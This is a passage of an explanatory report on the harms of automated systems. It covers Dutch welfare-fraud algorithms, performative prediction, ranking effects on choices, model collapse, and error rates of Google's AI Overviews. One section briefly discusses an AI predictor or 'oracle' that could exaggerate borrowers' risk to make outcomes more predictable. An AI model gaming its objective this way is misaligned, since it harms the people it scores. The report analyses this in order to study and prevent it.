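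The authority used a machine-learning model, among other methods, to choose which parents to investigate. The Dutch privacy regulator and the press criticised the model for using income and whether a parent was a Dutch national. Lighthouse says the extent of the model's role "remains unclear", so nobody can reliably estimate its share of the harm. The model could bring a parent to an official's attention, but the rules made the consequences ruinous. For years the authority reclaimed a family's entire allowance over small errors in paperwork, and the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted this until 2019. Even with an unbiased model, these rules would have ruined families, though perhaps different ones. In the estimate of expected harm, the rules mainly raised the severity of each error, while the model affected who was exposed to it.

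### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019 and tried to avoid these mistakes. The model would assess new welfare applications and replace the caseworker who decides which ones need investigation. It used 15 pieces of information, such as assets and earlier benefits, and excluded gender, nationality and age. Any application scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated.

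When Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for the code and documents in January 2023, the city complied at once. Lighthouse could not legally receive applicants' records, so it designed tests that the city ran on its own computers, and the city returned only totals. But according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, the city council learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start. A committee that included welfare recipients had known since 2021 and had asked the city to stop. It argued that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

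Amsterdam first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city's main measure of fairness was the share of each group that the model flagged wrongly, which was 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% for Dutch ones. The bias ran the other way by another common measure, the share of flags that were wrong, which was 39.6% for Dutch applicants and 33.3% for non-Dutch ones. When groups differ in how often their applications need checking, making a model fairer by one measure generally makes it less fair by another. The city chose its measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

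To correct the bias, Amsterdam changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had deserved investigation and more to those whose applications had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. This almost eliminated the gap between nationalities on the old applications. The city then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in mid-2023.

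| | More often wrongly flagged: nationality | More often wrongly flagged: sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, old applications | Roughly equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The bias had returned in the opposite direction. The model also flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was no better at finding the applications that needed checking. A cut-off set too low would explain the extra flags, but not the reversal. The reversal may have been partly chance, since there were few applications, but the project's manager said the city could not be sure the model didn't discriminate. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. Testing had cost the city about €500,000, but it had kept the number of people exposed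 to the model small.

Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, even though its own tests had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that this also meant choosing a biased process. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but had postponed it several times by mid-2025. Opening an algorithm to scrutiny can lead officials to drop it for faults they tolerate in a less visible human process.

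### Does publicity help to correct errors?

The argument for publicity is that outsiders can find errors only in what they can see, and that officials take more care when they expect someone to look. Without outside scrutiny, a bad system can last a long time. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*, which reconstructed the calculations, more than a hundred Dutch municipalities used a crude spreadsheet to score benefit recipients for fraud over two decades. In the town of Nissewaard, an outside review found that the fraud model gave different results for the same input (Tweede Kamer, 2021). Even a caseworker who used such a model every day would have no reason to suspect this basic fault if they saw only one score per person. The town stopped using the model.

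A few outsiders can provide enough scrutiny if they have access and the city has to take them seriously. Rotterdam's court of audit, the Rekenkamer, examined the fraud model before the journalists obtained it. In *gekleurde technologie*, published in April 2021, the auditors warned that the model could produce biased results, partly because low literacy can act as a proxy for ethnic background. They also found that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than older methods. The city accepted all six recommendations and stopped using the model later that year. The Pulitzer Center article on Amsterdam credits Lighthouse's 2023 investigation with forcing the suspension, but by then the model had been out of use for more than a year.

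Publishing the audit probably added pressure. Within days, the trade union FNV and the civil-rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) called on the council to halt the profiling. After the model's documents were later released, El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023) used them in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* to advise municipalities outside Rotterdam on which information a fraud model may use. They accepted age and missed appointments, and rejected gender, postcode, low literacy and caseworkers' ratings of assertiveness.

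Amsterdam found the reversed bias itself. The journalists confirmed it and also found that the model wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, which the city had not checked. The prospect of criticism also seems to have mattered. Groot Wassink told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him.

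Publishing the model and its error rates is different from publishing people's scores, which would have been much worse than keeping them secret. If Rotterdam had put its ranking online, Ceelie's neighbours could have read that the city considered her a likely fraud, but they could not have judged whether the model was any good without knowing how the scores were calculated and how often investigations confirmed them. A city can release that information without naming anyone, though Rotterdam's chart file shows how easily personal records can be released with it by accident. A city that runs outsiders' tests itself, as Amsterdam did, avoids this danger, but the outsiders have to trust the totals they receive. Lighthouse saw no sign of tampering, but Amsterdam could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

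A city's published information can also be out of date. The *Researchworthiness* entry on Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, a government website meant to inform citizens, was last changed in September 2025. That version still said the model treated almost all groups more equally than the existing process. It listed the model as out of use but did not mention the error rates from the pilot, so someone relying on the entry would conclude that the model was fair.

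Like the consumers in the TransUnion case, Rotterdam's recipients could hardly contest a label they did not know about. Oran waited five months for the scores he had requested. The minister told parliament that authorities generally need not tell people in advance that they are under investigation. But once a follow-up investigation begins, they must say that an algorithm led to it and explain how the algorithm works. El Aazani and colleagues judged Rotterdam's model too complex to explain meaningfully to citizens, so the city would have struggled to meet the second requirement. They recommended simpler models and letters that state the selection criteria.

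SyRI, a Dutch national system for detecting fraud, could draw on 17 categories of personal data, according to AlgorithmWatch's *High-Risk Citizens*. The government kept the risk model secret, arguing that people could otherwise adjust their behaviour to evade checks. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against the law behind SyRI, partly because outsiders could not verify how the system worked.

The worry about evasion is reasonable for information that a claimant controls. Someone who knows that missed appointments raise the score can turn up on time and go on hiding income. The worry is much weaker for age, Rotterdam's most important input, because claimants cannot change it. Error rates would barely help anyone cheat, so fear of evasion is a poor reason to withhold them. A city can also keep its exact cut-off secret, or it can release a model after retiring it, as Rotterdam did, although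 that is too late for the people the model has already selected. El Aazani and colleagues recommend continuing to investigate some people at random, mainly to check for bias. Random checks also limit evasion, because a claimant who has learned how to get a low score can still be picked.

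## Search rankings and published forecasts: outputs that change what they measure

Public forecasts and rankings may change the behaviour of far more people than a city's fraud score does. Voters respond to polls, and people tend to choose songs and web pages that are popular or ranked near the top. This complicates the estimate of expected harm, which is based on a fixed error rate for the system. When an output is published, people's responses to it can make a correct output wrong or a wrong one correct.

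### Private and public forecasts

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because a public forecast can defeat itself. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the debate that followed. The classic reply came from Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and from Herbert Simon, who wrote about election polls in the same year. They asked whether someone who can make a correct private forecast can also make a correct public one, which people may act on.

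Suppose a private poll correctly puts a candidate's support at 60%. Suppose also that some supporters drift away when their candidate looks safe, so that each point by which a published forecast P exceeds 50 costs the candidate half a point:

support = 60 − 0.5(P − 50)

If the pollster publishes 60, support falls to 55, and the forecast is five points too high. If the pollster publishes 55 instead, fewer supporters drift away and support is 57.5. Setting support equal to the published forecast P and solving gives P = 56.7, the forecast that comes true. It would have been wrong if the pollster had kept it private, because support reaches 56.7 only when people hear the forecast.

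The answer depends on how voters react, and even the direction of their reaction is uncertain. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues describe a bandwagon effect, in which voters move toward the leading party, and an underdog effect, in which they move toward the trailing one. Published studies differ on how strong each effect is. The table shows what happens to the same correct private poll under four invented reactions.

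| Reaction to each point above 50 | Support if the pollster publishes 60 | Forecast that comes true |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate loses a quarter of a point | 57.5 | 58 |
| Candidate loses half a point | 55 | 56.7 |
| Candidate loses one and a half points | 45 | 54 |
| Candidate gains half a point | 65 | 70 |

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains a general condition under which some public forecast will match the outcome it influences. The outcome is p = R(P), where P is the public forecast and the function R describes how the outcome responds to it. A self-consistent forecast, for which R(P) = P, exists if R is bounded and continuous. Continuous means that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. When the forecast is a single percentage, the outcome can't be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 100,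 so because R is continuous, the two must be equal at some forecast from 0 to 100.

If support jumps at some value of the forecast, there may be no point where forecast and outcome match. Suppose a rival party spends its last campaign money only if the published forecast is above 58, and that support is 55 if it spends the money and 60 if it does not. Any forecast up to 58 produces 60, and any forecast above 58 produces 55, so no single forecast comes true. Perdomo shows that choosing the forecast at random avoids this problem. Here the pollster could publish 58 with 60% probability, and a number very slightly above 58 otherwise. Support would then average 58, matching the average forecast, although each forecast would still miss by two or three points.

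Palacio-Vera objects that finding the correct public forecast requires knowing R, including how many people will believe the forecast, so a correct forecast may exist without anyone being able to discover it. A pollster who expected the half-point reaction and published 56.7 would be 1.7 points too low if voters reacted half as strongly. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled an economy under uncertainty and found that even if the economy was otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct forecast might not exist unless it used only a very narrow class of data.

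Perdomo offers a way to learn without knowing R in advance. The forecaster publishes predictions over many rounds, adjusts the forecasting rule after each outcome, and then picks one of these past rules at random for each new case. With enough rounds, the forecasts match the outcomes on average, even if R has jumps. This procedure is realistic for a bank with thousands of borrowers or a school system with thousands of pupils, but much less useful for forecasting a single election.

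A forecast that comes true can still do harm. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a road they expect to be crowded are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If an AI system wrongly announced that a sound bank was about to fail, and depositors believed it, the bank might fail. Anyone who later compared the forecast with the outcome would judge it correct. An assessor of such outputs therefore has to ask what would have happened without publication.

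### Performative prediction

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. This can happen even if the prediction is never published, because the bank itself acts on it. The feedback can therefore occur with an internal system such as Rotterdam's, whose scores affected which investigation results the city had for training a later model.

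In ordinary machine learning, a developer looks for the model that makes the smallest errors on a fixed body of data. Here the data depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using that model, and ℓ is the loss, a measure of how bad an error is. The performative risk is the average loss on the data the model itself brings about:

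PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ), with each case Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this model has produced. Retraining a stable model on that data gives the same model back, but a different model might still do better on the data it would produce itself.

A loan example, adapted from one in the paper with numbers added, shows the difference. Suppose 70% of a group of borrowers would default at the standard interest rate. The bank charges more interest when it predicts more risk, so each point of predicted risk above 50% adds 0.2 percentage points to the actual default rate. The bank first predicts 70% and observes 74%. It retrains the model, predicts 74% and observes 74.8%. The predictions eventually settle at 75%, which matches the default rate they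 produce. The model now looks perfectly calibrated in the bank's records, which give no sign that it has raised the default rate by five percentage points.

The performatively optimal prediction is 83.3%, although only 76.7% of the borrowers would then default. Its average squared error is slightly lower than that of the stable prediction, 0.183 against 0.188, because pushing more people into default makes the outcomes easier to predict. So a system that minimised this error over the long run would exaggerate the borrowers' risk and harm them more than one that made the stable prediction.

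A training process finds one or the other of the two depending on whether it accounts for the model's influence. Ordinary retraining treats each round's outcomes as given, so if it settles at all, it settles on a stable model. *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, a post on the Alignment Forum, studies the same equation for an AI "oracle" whose predictions change the probability of the predicted event. A stop gradient is an instruction to ignore one route of influence when adjusting a model. If training ignores the prediction's effect on the event, it leads the oracle toward predictions that come true and gives it no incentive to choose the more predictable future.

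Retraining does not always settle. Perdomo and colleagues give a condition in terms of three quantities. Sensitivity, ε, is how far the data can shift for a given change in the model. The smoothness constant, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the model or the data change. The strong-convexity constant, γ, measures how firmly the loss curves upward around its minimum, which keeps the best model from moving far when the data change a little. Repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if

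ε < γ/β

For a single forecast judged by squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is that the outcome moves by less than one point for each point of change in the forecast. This holds for the pollster whose candidate loses half a point for each point added to the forecast. Publishing 60, then 55, 57.5, 56.25 and so on halves the error at every step and approaches the self-consistent forecast of about 56.7. If the candidate loses one and a half points instead, the same procedure gives 60, 45, 67.5 and 33.75, moving farther from the self-consistent forecast of 54 each time.

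Retraining in smaller steps can help. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes a version that adds a penalty for large changes. If the last pollster always published the average of the previous forecast and the latest result, the sequence would be 60, 52.5, 54.4, and then very nearly 54. The review also notes that simple retraining has limits, and describes a variant meant to protect groups poorly represented in the data.

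Even when retraining settles on a stable model, that model may be poor. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close when the data respond weakly to the model. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the response is stronger, though still within the condition above, and retraining leads to the model with the highest performative risk.

Perdomo constructs an extreme case in which an event's probability is one percentage point closer to 50% than the forecast, except that a forecast of exactly 50% produces a probability of 51%.

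and a forecast just above it produces about 49%. A forecaster who switches at random between these two numbers is right on average, but learns nothing about which events will happen, and has an average squared error of about 0.25. Forecasting either 0% or 100% every time would reduce that to 0.01. If the event is a default, the first choice means that nearly everyone repays and the second that nearly everyone defaults, yet both score equally well on accuracy.

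### Download counts in a music market

To measure how publication affects people's choices, an experimenter needs to run events from the same starting point more than once. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) did this with a website offering 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download the songs.

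The researchers randomly assigned about 1,400 participants to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the rest among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, whose members also saw how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All download counts started at zero. Because assignment was random, the worlds could differ only through luck and the influence of earlier choices on later ones.

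Each of the two experiments included roughly half the participants. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid, randomly ordered for each person. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, while the independent group saw a column in random order.

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in each of the eight worlds than in the independent group. Songs' popularity also varied between worlds by more than chance differences between independent groups would explain. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

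The download counts were accurate, but they partly recorded the effect of earlier counts. They would still have looked like good evidence of quality to a visitor who saw only one world. The counts were small enough for a few early choices to matter. In the first experiment, the eight worlds had 6,626 downloads in total, an average of about 17 per song in each world.

Inequality and unpredictability were both greater in the second experiment, where popularity also determined a song's position. This comparison is weaker than the one between groups within an experiment, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two experiments. For example, about 36% of participants were female in the first and 74% in the second. The researchers doubted that the difference in recruitment had much effect. The second experiment also can't separate the effect of showing the numbers from the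 effect of ordering the songs by popularity.

*Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) repeated the experiment with 2,930 participants who were generally older and had different tastes, and obtained similar results. *Leading the Herd Astray* tested the effect of false information by inverting the songs' displayed popularity in an experiment where 12,207 participants could listen to and download them. Over time, the false popularity became real for most songs, but not for the market as a whole.

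The songs were free and by unknown bands, so listeners had little other information and risked little by choosing badly. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, where advertising and reviews add to it. But it could be weaker where people know the products well or a bad choice costs them money.

### How much a search result's position matters

A page's position in search results affects how many people open it. In *An engine not a camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt measured this effect without access to the search engine's systems. They wrote a browser extension called Powermeter, which reordered Google and Bing results before the user saw them.

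Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 volunteers used the extension during their ordinary searches. For each search, it randomly kept the original order, swapped two of the first three results, or hid advertisements and shopping boxes. The change took about 40 milliseconds, too quick for people to notice. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the search terms or the pages visited. It collected 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after the researchers removed each person's first four days and any results the software could not identify reliably. Almost 99% came from Google.

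In the original order, the first result received 43% of clicks. When the extension moved that result down one place, its share fell to 24%, a loss of about 44% of its clicks. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points, or more than 60%. The second result lost 39% of its clicks when it moved to third place.

Other items on the page matter as well. On searches where Google normally displayed a shopping box, the combination of a one-place drop with added advertisements and boxes reduced the first result's clicks by 66%. Only 3.2% of the recorded events came from such searches, so this estimate rests on much less data. (AI summaries such as Google's AI Overviews now also appear above many search results.)

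Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore describe all the tested orders as close to performatively stable. If a search engine treated clicks as a simple measure of relevance, the clicks would appear to confirm almost any of these orders, including a mistaken one. Relevance still had some effect, since Google's original first result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when moved there.

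The researchers had contacted the volunteers personally, so they may not represent search users in general. But in its case against Google for favouring its own shopping service, the European Commission had reported an effect of similar size in Britain for a two-place move. The experiment also tested only small changes. The Commission's case file mentions a more disruptive experiment on Bing, which had to end after a week because the quality of the results suffered.

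The researchers used their results to estimate performative power, the largest average change in people's behaviour that a platform could cause by choosing a different action from a given set. *Performative Power* (2022) applies the same idea to older data on search advertisements. Moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing, about 21% of the second slot's usual rate. This effect is proportionally much smaller than the one for ordinary results, so the effect of position varies with what people are looking at.

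Position can also affect attitudes. In a newer experiment, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), a browser extension intercepted new posts on X, sent them to a server for scoring, and reordered them. This raised or lowered participants' exposure to hostile partisan content, which changed their feelings about political opponents.

For a risk estimate, these experiments mean that a search engine partly determines how many people see its errors. On average, a page with a false claim would get about 1.8 times as many clicks in first place as in second. If the engine learned from those clicks, it could keep the page in first place. Occasionally changing the order at random helps to distinguish clicks due to a page's appeal from clicks due to its position, much as random investigations help a city to check a fraud model.

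### Published AI text as training data

Language models learn largely from text on the web, which now includes a lot of text written by earlier models. A published output can therefore influence later models even if almost nobody reads it. An output kept in a private file can do so only if somebody adds the file to a training set.

Shumailov and colleagues made the danger widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Rare material tended to disappear first, and later generations produced increasingly strange text. In one example, the ninth generation answered a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The decline was much smaller when the researchers kept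 a tenth of the original data in each round.

A simplified example shows why the original data matter so much. Suppose a model learns only the average of 1,000 numbers, then generates 1,000 new numbers scattered around that average for the next model. Each generation adds a small chance error to the errors it inherits, so after 50 generations the expected squared error is 50 times its first-generation value. If a tenth of every training set is fresh human data, each inherited error shrinks by a tenth per generation, and the expected squared error never exceeds about 5.3 times its first-generation value. In the terms of performative prediction, the human data reduce the response to less than one point for each point of change.

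In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied to the collapse result by arguing that people add AI text to the web without deleting what was there before, so new models should train on the original data plus the output of every earlier generation. This prevented collapse in their experiments with models of text, images and molecules. For a simple statistical model, they also proved that the error stays below about 1.64 times its first-generation value, whereas it grows in proportion to the number of generations if each new data set replaces the last.

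AI text can still harm a model when developers keep the original data. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2025), Dohmatob and colleagues found that even one synthetic example in a thousand could stop a model from improving as its training set grew. The two findings are compatible, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) counted eight meanings of "model collapse" in the research, and argued that the most catastrophic predictions rely on unrealistic assumptions, such as that developers discard all their earlier data.

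These studies mostly measure a model's average quality, which can stay high while a particular falsehood persists. If a model's false accusation against someone appears online and other websites copy it, a later model may learn it from several pages that appear independent. Keeping the older human text in the training data would do little to correct the accusation if that text never mentioned the person.

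## Google's AI Overviews: a small error rate at very large reach

AI Overviews, the search summaries that contained false claims about two Munich publishers, may well have more readers than any other AI-written text. Google puts them at or near the top of its results page and said in May 2026 that they reached more than 2.5 billion users (Fortune, 2026). Unlike a chatbot, which people choose to open, an Overview appears with an ordinary search, and some readers may not realise that an AI wrote it.

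### How Google makes an Overview and decides when to show it

Google's Gemini models write Overviews from indexed web pages and link to the sources, according to *Explaining AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026). Google's search system finds relevant pages, and Gemini composes an answer from them instead of relying only on its training. This method is known as retrieval-augmented generation. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) explains that a reader can, in principle, trace every claim to a linked page. Google says this makes Overviews less likely to invent information than other AI systems.

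Google says it leaves out Overviews where they would add little or where the topic is sensitive or dangerous, but it does not publish its criteria. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending American searches in March and April 2026 and got an Overview for 13.7% of them. The share was 7.5% for politics and 26.6% for health. It was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest. Xu and colleagues suspect that people who type full questions tend to know less about the subject and rely more on the answer.

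### The Oumi analysis

The New York Times asked Oumi, a start-up that makes software for building and checking AI models, to measure how often Overviews are right. The newspaper published the results in April 2026.

Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026. The questions came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of short factual questions with known answers. Oumi's software captured each Overview and the passages it linked to. Oumi then used one AI model, GPT-5, to check whether the answer was correct, and another, its own HallOumi++, to check whether the passages supported each claim.

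The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that 85% of the Overviews were correct in October and 91% in February, after Google had replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3. But among the correct answers, the share that the linked sources did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Multiplying these figures shows that the share of Overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%. (Oumi gives 39% for February.) Readers can't confirm an unsupported answer by following the links, even if it is true.

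Some of the errors occurred even though Google had found the right page. In one Overview, Google linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but wrote that there was no record of his induction. In another, it used the right tourism site for Goldsboro, North Carolina, but named the wrong river.

The 91% accuracy figure covers only the answer to the question asked. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions an Overview that correctly gave Dick Drago's age at death but got the date wrong. Oumi's test would count such an answer as correct.

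Google said the study had "serious holes". It objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and does not resemble what people search for, and it prefers a smaller version that its own staff have checked. Oumi replied that each Gemini model's scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points. But a three-point difference in the 91% score could change the error rate by a third, from 9% to 6% or 12%.

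The automated grading adds more uncertainty. Oumi checked samples of the AI judges' work by hand, but the sample it describes for HallOumi++ contained only 25 Overviews. Small grading errors also add up, because an Overview fails if even one claim is judged unsupported. A grader that wrongly rejected 2% of claims would fail about 23% of fully supported Overviews with 13 claims each. Oumi also compared claims only with the linked passages, although Gemini may have used other parts of the same pages. It left out Overviews whose passages it could not locate, so the percentages are probably based on fewer than 4,326 answers.

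Xu and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using real searches and reading each linked page in full. They split 7,491 Overviews into 98,020 claims and used an AI model to compare each claim with the sources. Human reviewers checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. The sources supported 89% of the claims, compared with 67% in Oumi's test. Another 7.0% of the claims did not appear in the sources, 2.7% contradicted them, and the sources conflicted with one another on 1.4%.

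Even so, only 42% of the Overviews had support for every claim, which is close to Oumi's result. An Overview averages about 13 claims, so even a modest rate of unsupported claims leaves most Overviews with at least one.

The estimate that 11% of claims lack proper support is probably too high. The researchers did not read linked social media posts and videos, and if those supported every claim they might have supported, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts had also changed by the time the software read the linked pages. But the test doesn't measure truth, since an Overview that repeats a false page passes.

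### From 9% to tens of millions an hour

The Times article's most widely repeated number was its estimate that Google gives "tens of millions of erroneous answers every hour", quoted in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?* The estimate starts from Google's statement, on its marketing site Think with Google, that people make more than five trillion searches a year. That is about 571 million searches an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million.

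This calculation assumes that every search shows an Overview. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) assumes that half do, which gives about 26 million errors an hour. *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026) reports July estimates of this share from two analytics companies, 43% from Similarweb and 48% from Semrush. Pew Research Center found a share of 18% in March 2025.

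| Share of searches with an Overview | Overviews per hour | Wrong answers per hour at a 9% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 571 million | 51 million |
| Half (Chandler's assumption) | 285 million | 26 million |
| 43% (Similarweb, July 2026) | 245 million | 22 million |
| 18% (Pew, March 2025) | 103 million | 9 million |

The 9% is uncertain too. SimpleQA consists of questions that at least one AI model got wrong in earlier testing, so its error rate is probably higher than the rate for everyday searches. But every SimpleQA question has one short answer, such as a date or a name, that a grader can check, while people also ask Google what to eat during an illness or whether a company is honest. SimpleQA results are weak evidence of how accurate those answers are, and they may be better or worse.

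The underlying model's error rate is no substitute for the error rate of AI Overviews. Chandler reports that in Google's own tests, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information in 28% of its answers on its own and was more accurate when combined with search. The tests may not be directly comparable, but 28% is probably an overestimate for Overviews.

The number of wrong answers is only one part of an estimate of expected harm. Although AI Overviews reach a very large audience, each wrong answer usually appears on only one person's screen. That person may scroll past it, know it is wrong, or believe it and never use the information. A popular question can produce the same mistake many times, though Overviews can also differ between identical searches made seconds apart.

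Suppose that people read half of the 26 million wrong answers an hour and believe half of those they read. They would then form 6.5 million false beliefs an hour. If one in 100,000 of those beliefs leads to serious harm, that means 65 serious cases an hour. If one in ten million does, that means one case roughly every hour and a half. These shares are invented, and Oumi measured none of them, but the result depends on them at least as much as on the error rate.

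### More accurate answers, more errors

Cutting the error rate from 15% to 9% removes 40% of errors, but if use also grows by two thirds, the total number of errors stays the same. For example, 100 million Overviews at 15% and 167 million at 9% both contain about 15 million errors.

Use has probably grown much faster than that. According to Similarweb, the share of searches with an Overview rose from about 15% to 43%, and Search Engine Roundtable had reported figures of 13% to 20% a year earlier. The older share and the October error rate together imply that about 2.3% of all searches showed a wrong Overview. The newer share and the February rate imply 3.9%, an increase of about 70%. Google would have had to cut the error rate to about 5% to prevent any increase. This estimate is rough because the dates don't match exactly, and it leaves out growth in the number of searches. Kanchwala's *Google's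 AI Push Is Lifting Search* says that in October 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reported the fastest yearly growth in searches for five years.

Google can also change the reach of Overviews quickly. DemandSphere's *AI Overviews on branded queries tripled in September* (2026), a post by a company that sells search-tracking tools, reports daily checks of searches for brand names. For most of September, about 27% of these searches showed an Overview. On 27 September the share jumped to 90.5% and then stayed above 80%. If the error rate stayed the same, the number of wrong statements shown in these searches roughly tripled overnight, and testing the model again would not have revealed the increase.

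Counting only Overviews also leaves out AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search. Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that AI Mode had passed a billion monthly users and that Google had combined it with Overviews in a single search experience. Goodwin (2026) reported in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* that AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of searches in Similarweb's data by October.

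More errors in total do not necessarily mean that people are worse informed, because the number of correct answers has grown as well. The Decoder points out that Oumi did not test whether people would have done better with ordinary search results. If ordinary results would have left them with a wrong answer 12% of the time, an Overview that is wrong 9% of the time helps them, but it hurts them if that figure would have been 5%, regardless of how many Overviews Google shows. The quality of the sources doesn't settle the question, since Xu and colleagues found that the sites linked in Overviews were more credible on average than all the sites on the first page of results, but slightly less credible than the top three.

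### How often readers check

Few people open the sources an AI summary cites. In a Pew study that Chandler describes, people clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of the visits where one appeared. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits without a summary.

The last comparison is not quite fair, because searches that produce summaries differ from those that do not. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment that avoids this problem. Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%, and users reported no greater satisfaction. Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand* (2026) reports a similar trend across all American searches, with 68% ending without a click in early 2026, up from 60% in 2024.

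Readers who don't open a source may trust the Overview, but they may also have ignored it or already known the answer, so the lack of a click is weak evidence that they believed it. A controlled experiment, also cited by Xu and colleagues, provides better evidence. In it, AI summaries on mock search pages shifted people's attitudes and their support for policies, so at least some readers take in the content of the summaries.

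*Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reports that since December 2026 Google has shown website owners how many clicks they get from Overviews. This should make it easier to measure how often people visit the sources, but not whether they visit to check a claim. Checking would have been little use for many of the answers in Oumi's test, because the links did not fully support them.

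### Wrong health answers

In January 2026 The Guardian reported that Overviews were giving people dangerous medical information. One advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Experts said this was the opposite of the right advice and might increase a patient's risk of death, according to TechSpot. Overviews about liver blood tests listed numbers with little context and did not account for a patient's sex or ethnicity, Gizmodo reports. Health professionals feared that people with serious liver disease would think their results were normal and delay seeing a doctor, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. Travel Tomorrow reports that searches about women's cancer tests also produced "completely wrong" answers.

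Google replied that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", and that the Overviews linked to reputable sources and recommended expert advice. But it removed the Overviews for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and for the same question about liver function tests. Android Authority notes that Google removed them for specific phrases, not for health searches in general. Reworded questions about liver tests could still bring up an Overview, according to IBTimes UK.

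Google could do this quickly because it did not have to improve the model. It stopped showing AI Overviews for certain phrases but still showed them for others with the same meaning. This can work well for a mistake that many people see through the same search, but it works badly for mistakes spread over millions of rare searches, which journalists are unlikely to find.

Xu and colleagues found that Overviews agreed with their sources most often on health, at 94.8% of claims, though the sample included only 74 health Overviews. The two findings are compatible, because an Overview could copy a normal range accurately from a hospital's website and pass a claim-by-claim check, yet mislead a patient by leaving out that the range depends on age or sex.

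An average error rate also gives every mistake the same weight. One Overview in Oumi's test gave the Bob Marley Museum's opening year as 1987 instead of 1986, which will hurt almost nobody. If we judge dangerous dietary advice to a cancer patient to be a million times worse, then giving it to 26 patients is as bad as getting 26 million museum dates wrong.

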